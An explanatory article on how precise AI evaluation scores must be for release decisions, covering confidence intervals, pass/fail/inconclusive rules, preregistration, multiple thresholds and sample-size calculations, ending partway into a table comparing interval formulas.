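# How precise AI evaluation results must be before a deployment decision

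## What makes an evaluation result precise enough to decide on?

AI evaluations test what AI models can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they could cause. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back, and buyers use them to choose between models. The decision often depends on how one number, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, compares with a required value. Because the test uses a limited set of questions, another set of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different number. A result is precise enough to decide on when this chance variation is too small to change the decision.

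Few evaluators report how large the variation is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published test collections with a scoring method) and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of them. The conference post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* links unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons to the habit of treating a language model as a fixed function that gives the same answer every time.

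### Scores, thresholds and release rules

An evaluation set is the collection of test items used to score a model. An item is one question or task, such as a multiple-choice biology question or a bug to fix in a program, and a trial is one attempt at it. Evaluators often run several trials per item, because a model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The "temperature" setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, some variation persists even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests on its machines.

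With one trial per item and pass-or-fail marking, the observed score is the share of items the model got right. The true score, which nobody can observe, is the average the model would get over all the items that could have gone into the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plainer account of the same work, describes the aim as measuring a model's skill separately from luck in which questions were chosen.

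*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval around generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for which questions happened to be included. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision nearly always needs the generalized figure, because users will ask questions that aren't in the set.

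A threshold is a score, fixed in advance, that sets the minimum acceptable result for a useful skill or the maximum for a dangerous one. For dangerous capabilities, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from the security company Irregular, advises evaluators to set the threshold at the level where the capability becomes dangerous. A release rule states in writing which results lead to release, hold or further testing. A crude example is "Release if the observed score is at least 80%." On 50 independent items, a model whose true score is 75% would pass this rule about 26% of the time, and a model whose true score is 85% would fail it about 12% of the time.

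### From a score to an interval

The standard error is the usual measure of this chance variation. It gives the typical distance between the observed score and the true score over repeated evaluations. For independent items marked pass or fail, with one trial each, the formula is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed score as a fraction and n is the number of items. Because n sits under a square root, an evaluator who wants to halve the standard error needs four times as many items.

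A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above it. Over many repeated evaluations, 95% of intervals built by a sound method will contain the true score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true score lies inside the one interval they have. An interval's half-width is the distance from its centre to either end.

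Suppose a model gets 42 of 50 items right, and the threshold is 80%. The observed score is 84%, and the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 50), or 5.2 percentage points. The simple 95% interval runs from 73.8% to 94.2%.

With so few items, however, the simple interval is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores, and at 100 items the simple 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right, the simple interval shrinks to zero width, as if 20 correct answers out of 20 proved that the model never errs. They recommend the Wilson interval instead (or a Bayesian equivalent), which keeps every value of the true score that a standard significance test would not reject. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula, which in compact form is

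( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 42 of 50 this gives 71.5% to 91.7%, a half-width of about 10 points. The centre is 81.6%, a little below the observed score, because the method pulls small samples towards the middle of the scale.

So the result does not settle the decision, because the model could be well below the threshold or comfortably above it. The evaluation set is too small. The same 84% on 500 items would give an interval from 80.5% to 87.0%, all of it above the threshold.

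Often uncertainty matters in only one direction, since nobody will hold back a customer-service model because it might be better than required. A one-sided bound is a single limit that the true score lies above, or below, with stated confidence. The Wilson formula gives a 95% one-sided bound when z = 1.645. For a score of 42 out of 50, the lower bound is 73.8%, still under the threshold. If the 50 items had tested a dangerous skill, the upper bound, 90.7%, would matter instead. Someone must decide separately what a release rule should do when the true score could lie on either side of the threshold.

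### Precision and validity

An interval of this kind covers only random error. It does not show whether the evaluation is valid, meaning whether its items measure what the decision is about. Adding items narrows the interval around whatever the set measures but does not improve validity.

A precise score can still leave a developer unsure about a release if the test measures a different ability from the one the decision depends on. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis notes that many people cannot name the capital of Laos unprompted but can pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Her other example is closer to a real release decision. A model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols has not shown that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. A developer could run ten thousand planted-error items, get a confidence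 interval with a half-width under one point, and remain just as unsure whether the model can help with troubleshooting.

Benchmarks in regular use can measure something other than their stated subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models alike. One of them, BBQ, presents short social situations and is meant to reveal bias. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The items may explain this. For example, one says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" either because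 it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 items per benchmark, and at that size an accuracy near 84% has a half-width of a little over two points. That is fairly precise, but the number may measure the wrong trait. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report with a new commercial model. The evidence is indirect because it rests on correlations between rankings, and the researchers warn that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so weak agreement between benchmarks need not mean poor construction. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, did match its own label better than any of the alternatives they tried.

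How the items were chosen affects both the precision and the validity of a result. The standard error formula assumes random draws from the population of interest, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied exclusively on random sampling, while 12.3% relied exclusively on readily available data. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle, and a confidence interval computed from those problems would not reflect this limitation. Bean and colleagues conclude that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one, and cheaper to run. Setting a required number of items is therefore worthwhile only if the set already measures the right thing.

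### Why the requirements come before the run

Anyone who sets the requirements after seeing the result of 42 out of 50 can choose them to support the decision they already prefer. A manager who wants to release the model can replace the 95% one-sided bound with a 75% one, which raises the lower limit to 80.2%, just above the threshold. The manager can also lower the threshold to 70%, which the original 95% interval clears, or run more items and stop once the figures look right. A colleague who wants to hold the model back can keep the 95% interval and point to its lower end. Any of these choices might have been reasonable if made before seeing the result, but when made afterwards they reflect what people want to do with the model and give no information about the model itself.

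In science, this practice is called p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it yields the desired finding. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) studied it in research that uses language models to label data. In one task, models searched for AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020. AI writing tools were not yet widely available then, so any sizeable share was a false finding. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In 73.9% of the cases where a configuration produced the false finding on one model, it did not do so on the next model released.

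A second task, on food diaries, gave a similar 72.7%, but chance could account for much of that result. The researchers counted a result of 53% as a false finding where the truth was 50%, and in a sample of 100 pairs of days, coin-flipping would reach 53% or more about three times in ten. The peer-review result is better evidence that the choice of prompt can produce a false finding. Evaluators have the same freedom when they choose prompts and scoring rules for a release decision.

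The remedy is preregistration, which means writing down and agreeing on the plan before collecting the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice, and wants evaluators to review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before onboarding the model. The template from Thomas and colleagues covers the number of items, the dataset version, the prompts and settings, the statistical test and the treatment of unreadable answers. For a release decision, the plan also needs to state the threshold, the confidence level and the margin, which is the largest shortfall the decision-maker will accept.

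Preregistration works in other fields because the data do not exist yet, but a developer can privately run a finished model at any time and write the "plan" afterwards. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by committing to test a model that nobody has released. A developer judging its own model could get nearly the same protection by setting the requirements before training ends or by having an outside party hold the final test items.

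Planning ahead also shows which evaluations are too small to be worth running. An evaluation's power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists, and evaluators can calculate it before spending money on the run. On 50 items, for example, a model needs at least 45 correct answers for its one-sided 95% lower bound to pass 80%. A model whose true score is 84% would manage that about one time in six, so the evaluation's power to detect that four-point difference is about one in six.

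The final score may also rest on fewer items than the benchmark contains. Evaluators usually adjust prompts to get a model's best performance, and the International Network tells them to do this on separate items. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, which leaves 50 to 75 scored items in a benchmark of 250.

### The practical problems, in order

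Before the run, the evaluator must decide how much data to collect. This depends on the margin, the power and the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as the related items actually used. For example, ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages.

Adding items to an evaluation set after an unclear result can bias the answer unless evaluators planned for it. A set may also need replacing because of adaptive reuse or saturation. In adaptive reuse, developers repeatedly test on the set and let the results influence the next model. This gradually inflates scores on the set. A set is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored too little above the median one.

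When the requirement is relative, for example "no worse than the model now in use", the baseline's score also has random error, whether the baseline is an earlier model, a group of people or a control condition. A paired comparison, which tests both systems on the same items and analyses the difference on each one, removes part of that error but seldom all of it. In Miller's invented example, one model scores 83.6% and another 86.7% on the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. Even with pairing, the 95% interval for the first model's score relative to the second's runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 point ahead, so the first model could still be the better one.

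## How should a release rule treat a score that could lie on either side of the threshold?

When the confidence interval around a score contains the threshold, the true score could be on either side, so the release rule must specify whether the model passes. Three rules are in wide use. Under the simple rule, a model passes if its observed score exceeds the threshold. Under the strict rule, it passes only if the one-sided lower bound exceeds the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. Under the lenient rule, it passes unless the one-sided upper bound falls below the threshold, which puts the burden on those who want to block the release. All three rules give the same result when the score is far from the threshold.

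### Who has to prove what

Under the strict rule, whoever wants to release the model must show that it is good enough, so doubt counts against release. The lenient rule allows release unless whoever wants to hold the model back can show that it falls short. The simple rule puts the burden of proof on neither side and leaves close cases to chance.

Manufacturers and their customers faced this choice long before AI evaluators did. JCGM (2012), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls the simple rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the consumer share the consequences of wrong decisions. It calls the strict rule "guarded acceptance", which lowers the consumer's risk of receiving a faulty product. It calls the lenient rule "guarded rejection", which lowers the producer's risk of being unable to sell a sound product. For a given measurement, lowering either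 risk raises the other.

Speeding tickets are a familiar example of guarded rejection. JCGM calculates that police using a radar gun with an uncertainty of 2% should wait for a reading of 107 km/h in a 100 km/h zone if they want to be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding.

### Error rates with 200 items

Suppose an evaluation set has 200 independent items, the threshold is 85%, and the bounds are one-sided with 95% confidence. By the usual normal approximation, a model whose true score is exactly 85% passes the simple rule 50% of the time, the strict rule 5% and the lenient rule 95%. Adding items does not change the 50% figure and only narrows the range of true scores for which the chance of passing is close to 50%. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) makes the same point about factory approvals, where a product exactly at the limit has about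 an even chance of passing a simple threshold, regardless of sample size.

The exact probabilities differ a little, because a model can only get a whole number of items right. If its true score is p and the rule requires at least k correct answers, then

P(pass) = Σ C(200, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 200

The rules can also use exact bounds. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for business use, gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) lower bound for k correct answers out of n as the 5% quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. This is the true score at which a model would get k or more items right only 5% of the time. With exact bounds, a model needs 171 correct answers to pass the simple rule, 179 to pass the strict rule and 162 to pass the lenient rule. The Wilson bounds give the same three cut-offs.

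| True score | Passes simple rule (171 or more correct) | Passes strict rule (179 or more) | Passes lenient rule (162 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| 85% | 47.0% | 4.1% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 98.4% | 64.8% | 99.99% |

The strict rule almost never passes a model that is five points below the threshold, but it holds back a model that is five points above it about 35% of the time. The lenient rule has the opposite fault and passes about 40% of models that are five points below. The simple rule does well in the top and bottom rows because five points is about two standard errors here, but it does worse on models closer to the threshold.

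The choice between "more than 85%" and "at least 85%" affects how often a simple rule passes a model at the threshold. The model would pass 47.0% of the time under the first wording and 54.9% under the second, because it gets exactly 170 of the 200 items right about 8% of the time.

The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, argues in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that the simple rule is not a valid decision rule on its own. Inspectors usually add a limit on the measurement's uncertainty. In one of JCGM's examples, an instrument passes only if its measured error is within the permitted limit and the uncertainty (about two standard errors) is at most a third of that limit. An AI developer could do the same by combining the simple rule with a maximum half-width.

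### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A release rule can also have a third outcome for when the data are too weak to decide. The model passes if the lower bound of the score's confidence interval is above the threshold and fails if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With 200 items and a threshold of 85%, a model passes with 179 or more correct answers and fails with 161 or fewer.

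The inconclusive zone, from 162 to 178, is wide. A model with a true score of 85% lands in it 91% of the time. Even a model at 80% lands there in 40% of evaluations, and a model at 90% in 35%. An evaluator using a set of this size should plan for inconclusive results.

Some recent AI work plans for inconclusive results. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tested a small language model working under external checks, sealed its decision rule in advance. The rule used exact one-sided 95% bounds and had three labels: supported, refuted and inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, sends inconclusive results to manual review instead of blocking deployment, on the grounds that teams may be willing to accept such results with human oversight. This is practical, but it lets the reviewer decide how to treat a result after seeing the score, which preregistration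 was meant to prevent. The release rule should therefore also specify in advance what the reviewer may do, such as order a second evaluation or approve a limited release.

A review zone also delays some good models. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports simulations of a gate that compares a new model with an earlier one and sends doubtful cases to review. This gate promoted truly better models in 71.5% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the scenario, compared with 76.7% to 99.8% for a gate that used only observed pass rates. But the gate with the review zone let through fewer truly worse models.

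*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a tool that tests a machine-learning model every time a developer submits a new version. The user sets a condition with a tolerance, such as "accuracy above 0.85, plus or minus 0.04", and a required reliability, such as 99.9%. The tool then calculates how many test items are needed. In this example, the condition is True if the measured accuracy is above 0.89, False if it is below 0.81, and Unknown in between.

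The user then chooses how the tool resolves Unknown. In "fp-free" mode (free of false positives), the tool treats Unknown as False and rejects the model, which is the strict rule. In "fn-free" mode (free of false negatives), it treats Unknown as True and accepts the model, which is the lenient rule. Neither mode fully rules out the errors it is named for, because the guarantee holds only with the stated reliability.

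Renggli and colleagues found that users who wanted steady improvement needed fp-free mode, while most of those who set a minimum quality needed fn-free. The more lenient fn-free mode is suited to catching accidental blunders, because a badly broken model will score far below the minimum, but it gives little protection against a model that is slightly below it. The choice of mode does not always matter. When the researchers ran the tool on eight successive versions of an emotion classifier, both modes ended with the seventh version active.

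### Why the cautious bound changes sides

Unlike in the earlier example, a high score in a test of a dangerous capability counts against release, so the strict rule uses the upper bound. Suppose the 200 items test a dangerous skill, and the developer considers a model safe to release if its true score is below 15%. Under the strict rule, the developer may release the model only if the upper bound is below 15%, which allows up to 21 solved items. Under the lenient rule, the developer may release it unless the lower bound is above 15%, which allows up to 38 solved items, an observed score of 19%.

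A developer who takes the rule "the lower bound must exceed the threshold" from a quality test and uses it to decide whether a model is dangerous reverses the burden of proof. The developer then releases any model that solves between 22 and 38 items, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

A safeguard test uses the lower bound again. For example, if the score is the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, the developer has to show that the true share is high enough. A single release can need both an upper bound to show that the model lacks one dangerous skill and a lower bound to show that the safeguards around another skill work.

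METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates the cautious approach in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. The developer presumes that a model has reached the dangerous tier for biological weapons if it performs about as well on proxy tests as three named models from 2025, whose makers took precautions because they could not rule out the danger. Only further evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, can overturn the presumption.

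Under the template, evaluators should also look for the upper limit of a model's capabilities, test safeguards under attack and widen the safety margin as uncertainty grows. The wider margin is needed partly because a statistical bound accounts only for random error. If poor prompts made the model underperform, the upper bound will be too low however many items the evaluators ran.

### Deriving the confidence level from costs

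The examples above used 95% out of habit. Decision theory offers a way to derive the level from the costs of the two possible errors. Let W be the cost of a wrongful release, meaning the release of a model that does not meet the threshold. Let D be the cost of a wrongful delay, meaning that the developer holds back a model that does. Let q be the probability, given the result, that the model does not meet the threshold. Releasing it then has an expected cost of qW, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q)D. Release is the cheaper choice when

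qW ≤ (1 − q)D, which rearranges to q ≤ 1 / (1 + W/D)

If a wrongful release is r times as bad as a wrongful delay, the decision-maker should tolerate a probability of error of at most 1/(1 + r). Jiang and Yang derive the same formula for factory approvals. When r is 19, the tolerated error is 5%, which corresponds to a one-sided 95% bound. With 200 items and a threshold of 85%, the model must then answer 179 correctly. It must answer 175 correctly when r is 4 (a tolerated error of 20%) and 182 when r is 99 (1%).

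The formula also covers the other two rules. If a wrongful delay and a wrongful release are equally bad, the tolerated error is 50%, which is the simple rule. The lenient rule with a 95% bound corresponds to a tolerated error of 95%. Anyone who uses it is acting as if a wrongful delay were 19 times as bad as a wrongful release, which few developers would say openly about a dangerous capability.

The derivation has two weak points. First, q is a probability about the model's true score, unlike a confidence level, so calculating it requires some belief about the score before the evaluation. The cut-offs above assume that every true score was equally likely beforehand, and a developer with earlier results on similar models would get different cut-offs. Second, the formula treats every wrongful release as equally bad, whether the model misses the threshold by a tenth of a point or by thirty points.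 Jiang and Yang accept this simplification to keep the rule easy to apply, but it is a serious one for a dangerous capability, where harm could rise steeply with the score.

### Cost-based levels against a fixed 95%

The main argument for basing the level on how bad each error would be is that a fixed level also implies how much worse one error is than the other, but nobody chose that ratio. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) makes this objection to fixed thresholds in general and argues that the trade-off between the two errors should depend on the costs, benefits and probabilities of all the outcomes.

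Drug approval shows how much the acceptable risk of error can vary. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on the burden of disease to estimate the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug, which is conventionally 2.5% in the United States. Their estimate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

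A fixed error level also doesn't control the share of approved products that are bad, which is probably what the public cares about most. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial* (2023) gives figures for tests with a 5% error level and 80% power. If one treatment in five works, 20% of the positive results are false, and this rises to 36% if only one in ten works.

However, costs are hard to estimate and easy to manipulate. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) acknowledges that it can be reasonable to aim for few false positives without estimating their cost. The developer usually knows most about the cost of a delay and gains most from exaggerating it. If it persuades the decision-maker that the cost ratio is 4 and not 19, a model whose true score is exactly 85% passes 18.8% of the time instead of 4.1%. A fixed 95% confidence requirement prevents this, although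 the developer can still argue about the threshold itself.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, study a regulator who cannot trust what an applicant claims to believe. Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R, and the regulator approves a useless product with probability α. A company with a useless product expects to gain αR − C from a trial, so the regulator must keep α below C/R to deter it from applying.

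This argument suggests setting the level from costs that outsiders can check, without relying on the applicant's own account. It does not favour one level for every case. For a trial that costs $50 million, Bates and colleagues conclude that the usual American standard is stricter than necessary for drugs that would earn $1 billion to $10 billion, and too loose for drugs that would earn $100 billion.

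By the same arithmetic, if an AI evaluation costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion, the error level would have to be below 0.1% to remove a developer's incentive to submit an inadequate model. This probably overstates the problem because it ignores lawsuits and damage to reputation, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge for drugs. Still, a 5% level that looks cautious to a statistician may do little to discourage a developer who can cheaply submit one model after another.

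A release rule can also be too strict. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) notes that a system that never releases anything satisfies every limit on wrongful release but has no practical value. The best compromise is probably a fixed default confidence level, such as 95%, with a different level allowed only if someone other than the developer sets the cost ratio and publishes it before the run.

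### When a model must pass several thresholds

Many releases depend on more than one threshold. A model may have to be accurate enough, refuse harmful requests often enough and stay below a limit on each of several dangerous skills. Under the strict rule, guarding against wrongful release does not require making each test stricter, even though ten tests create ten chances of error.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered products such as upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards, including ones for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a product that fails its standard. Berger proved that if a product must pass every test to be accepted, the chance of wrongful acceptance is also at most 5%, because a product that fails a standard must still pass the test for it. This holds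 however many tests there are and however their results are related. The chance comes closest to 5% when the product just misses one standard and easily meets all the others.

The strict rule can reject models whose true score is above the threshold. A model with a true score of 90% has a 64.8% chance of passing the rule on one 200-item evaluation with a threshold of 85%. If it must pass five such evaluations with independent results, its chance falls to 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all five, it would need about a 96% chance on each, which requires more items per evaluation.

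The lenient rule has the opposite problem, because one wrong "fail" is enough to hold a model back. A model exactly at the threshold on ten independent evaluations would fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. The evaluator must correct for this, most simply by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. Renggli and colleagues do so whenever a user combines several conditions, but by Berger's argument the division is necessary only in fn-free mode, not in fp-free mode.

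The calculation changes when several tests are imperfect measures of the same requirement. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a developer choosing among many candidate models, with 100 bad ones for every good one. Each test passes 30% of bad models and fails 5% of good ones. The developer wants 99% of the models that get through to be good.

If the tests' errors are independent, requiring a model to pass each of eight tests achieves this and keeps 66% of the good models. But similar tests often miss the same flaws. At a correlation of 0.3 between the underlying scores, the developer needs 74 tests and keeps 30% of the good models. At 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than 10%.

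Requiring a model to pass most tests is sometimes better than requiring it to pass all of them. With 20 independent tests, Pollanen finds that requiring 15 passes is enough to reach the 99% target, and almost every good model still meets the rule. This works only when the tests all measure the same requirement, because passing a cybersecurity test does not make up for failing a biology test. Pollanen keeps mandatory requirements as separate checks that a model must pass in full.

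These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real release decisions, and they are sensitive to a correlation that developers seldom measure. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 candidate models, 10 of them good, and accepts only those that pass all 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, 94% of the accepted models are good, but that share falls to 62% if the correlation is actually 0.4.

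## How wide may the interval be, and how many test items does that take?

On 200 items with a threshold of 85%, the strict rule holds back about 35% of models whose true score is 90%. Testing on more items reduces that share, and a developer can calculate before the run how many are needed. The number depends mainly on how far the expected score is above the threshold. A developer who expects 87% needs a much more precise measurement than one who expects 95%.

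A fixed requirement such as "plus or minus 5 points" ignores this gap, and it is usually chosen only because it is a round number. Singham (2016), in *Allocating a Data Collection Budget to Support Test and Evaluation Plans*, observes that testers of defence equipment often choose the half-width "on an ad hoc basis". AI researchers do much the same. *CELEUS* (2026), which studies ways to evaluate language models with fewer items, stops testing when the whole interval is 5 points wide, a half-width of 2.5. That is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, where a common target is convenient and nothing is being released. In a release decision, the threshold determines how much precision is enough.

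### Sizing for precision

The simplest calculation starts from the half-width. For independent items marked pass or fail, the half-width of the normal interval, written ε, is

ε = z √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of items:

n = z² p(1 − p) / ε²

Here p is the expected score, ε is the half-width of the interval, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives an example with an expected score of 80% and a half-width of 5 points, which requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246 items. Because ε is squared, a half-width of 2.5 points would require four times as many items (984), and a half-width of 1 point would require 25 times as many (6,147).

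The actual interval may be slightly wider than planned, because its width depends on the observed score. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* tests this by simulating a survey that compares two groups. The formula gave a sample size of 692 people per group for an interval 10 points wide. In 2,000 simulations of that size, the interval met the target only 54% of the time, although the widest was 10.2 points. A team that treats the half-width as a hard limit should add a few items to the calculated number.

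Singham also shows how to choose n from the cost of testing. If each item costs c, in the same units as the half-width, the sum of the half-width and the total cost is smallest at n = (zσ/2c)^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of a single item's result. With an expected score of 80%, σ is 0.4. A team that would pay for 100 items to narrow the half-width by one point should then use about 249, almost exactly the number in the Google example. But this formula assumes that a narrow interval is valuable in itself, and a team whose model is 20 points from the threshold gains very little from narrowing it.

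### Precision is not power

Using the example's 246 items gives an interval of roughly the planned width, but it doesn't guarantee any particular chance of passing. Suppose the model's true score is 80%, as expected, and the developer applies the strict rule with a one-sided 95% bound. The model then passes about 97% of the time if the threshold is 70%, about 59% if it is 75%, and about 18% if it is 78%, even though the half-width is 5 points in all three cases.

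The half-width has to be clearly smaller than the gap. The 75% case is the most likely to mislead, because a half-width equal to the gap sounds sufficient. The observed score varies around 80% and falls below it about half the time. When it does, the lower end of the interval usually drops below the threshold.

To find out how much smaller, call the threshold t and the true score p. The strict rule with a Wilson bound passes a model when its observed score is above

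t + z₁ √( t(1 − t) / n )

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided error of 5%. For the model to pass 80% of the time, this cut-off must lie 0.84 standard errors below its true score:

t + z₁ √( t(1 − t) / n ) = p − z₂ √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z₂ = 0.84

Solving for n gives

n = [ ( z₁ √(t(1 − t)) + z₂ √(p(1 − p)) ) / (p − t) ]²

For a threshold of 85% and a true score of 90%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.3, or about 0.84. Dividing this by the 0.05 gap between threshold and true score, squaring, and rounding up gives 283 items. The model then needs 251 correct answers to pass, a score of 88.7%.

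| True score | Gap to the 85% threshold | Items for 80% power | 95% half-width with that many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1 point | 7,733 | 0.8 points |
| 87% | 2 points | 1,894 | 1.5 points |
| 88% | 3 points | 824 | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 283 | 3.5 points |
| 92% | 7 points | 136 | 4.6 points |
| 95% | 10 points | 60 | 5.5 points |

The permitted half-width is between about half and three-quarters of the gap. As the gap shrinks, the number of items needed grows with its inverse square, and slightly faster here because scores vary more from run to run as they approach 50%. A developer who expects a score of 87% can either write about 1,900 items or improve the model. Raising the true score by three points would reduce the number needed by about 1,600.

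The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous skill, except that the model must score below a limit rather than above one. Showing that a model with a true score of 10% is below a 15% limit also takes 283 items, but failure rates near zero need different methods.

Sizing a test for power can take fewer items than sizing it for precision, or more, depending on the threshold. If the true score is 80%, power-based sizing needs 119 items with a threshold of 70% and 441 with a threshold of 75%, while a 5-point half-width requires 246. The University of Virginia Library prefers to size for precision, arguing that knowing how large a difference is will almost always be more useful than knowing that it exists. That argument is fair when people will use the score for several purposes, such as setting prices or warning users. For a decision that depends on one threshold, a team should calculate both numbers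 and use the larger if it needs both power and precision.

### What the assumptions cost

Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, did this calculation for a real project, a system meant to sort patients' written messages by urgency in the languages of a Rwandan health centre. The evaluation needs 710 messages to show overall accuracy above 82% if the true figure is 86%. The formula above gives 534. Most of the difference arises because Bayizere uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves an error of 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one side. The same choice raises the number of items in the earlier example from 283 to 363. A team should therefore write down whether "95%" refers to a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

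Bayizere also requires the power to stay at 80% or more for the next nine sample sizes. The cut-off must be a whole number of correct answers, so power does not rise steadily with sample size, and one sample size can reach 80% when slightly larger ones do not. In the example with 283 items, adding one more raises the cut-off from 251 correct answers to 252, and the chance of passing falls slightly.

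The assumed true score affects the number of test items needed far more than either of these details. One of Bayizere's requirements is that recall, the share of truly critical messages that the system labels critical, must exceed 91%. If the true recall is 95%, the evaluation needs 365 critical messages, compared with 145 at 97% and 1,535 at 93%. These figures assume independent items, but the items in the project's existing test set were far from independent, since its 17,942 rows came from nine sentences.

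### When nobody knows the expected score

When sizing a test for precision, a team can use 0.25 for p(1 − p) in the formula and be sure of having enough items, because the product peaks at 0.25, when the score is 50%. A half-width of 5 points then requires 385 items. If the score turns out to be 80%, the team has tested 139 more items than it needed, but that often takes less effort than debating the forecast.

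Power has no such worst case, because the number of items needed grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. The team can instead choose a score at which it would regret failing a model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for studies that compare medical systems, where researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter clinically and calculate the number of cases needed to detect it. For a single threshold, the team might decide that a model at 90% ought to pass, whatever the current model is likely to score. This choice depends on what users need, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can.

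A pilot run on a few items can give a poor estimate of the score. Singham warns that early results can make a system look less variable than it is, which leads to too few tests. For example, a model whose true score is 85% gets at least 19 of 20 pilot items right about one time in six. A team that then expects a score of 95% will calculate that it needs 73 items for a half-width of 5 points. If the true score is 85%, the half-width with 73 items will be about 8 points.

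Even a larger pilot gives only a rough idea of how many items the main evaluation needs. If a model gets 45 of 50 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true score runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. With a pass threshold of 85%, fewer than 60 items might be enough if the true score is near the top of that interval, but if it is below 85%, the model could pass only by luck. Pilots are more useful for finding broken items and estimating the cost per item.

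The most informative option is to calculate the number of test items needed for several plausible scores, as Bayizere did, and show the whole range to whoever pays for the evaluation. If the budget covers only 200 items, evaluators can record that limit in the plan, along with how often a model that ought to pass would fail.

### Which interval formula to use

The calculations so far have used normal approximations, which are good enough for planning at these sample sizes. At 246 items and a score of 80%, the half-width is 5.00 points by the normal formula and 4.98 by Wilson's. With a small test set, or a score near 0 or 100%, the choice of formula can change the deployment decision.

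| Formula | 95% interval for 48 correct out of 50 | 95% interval for 480 correct out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
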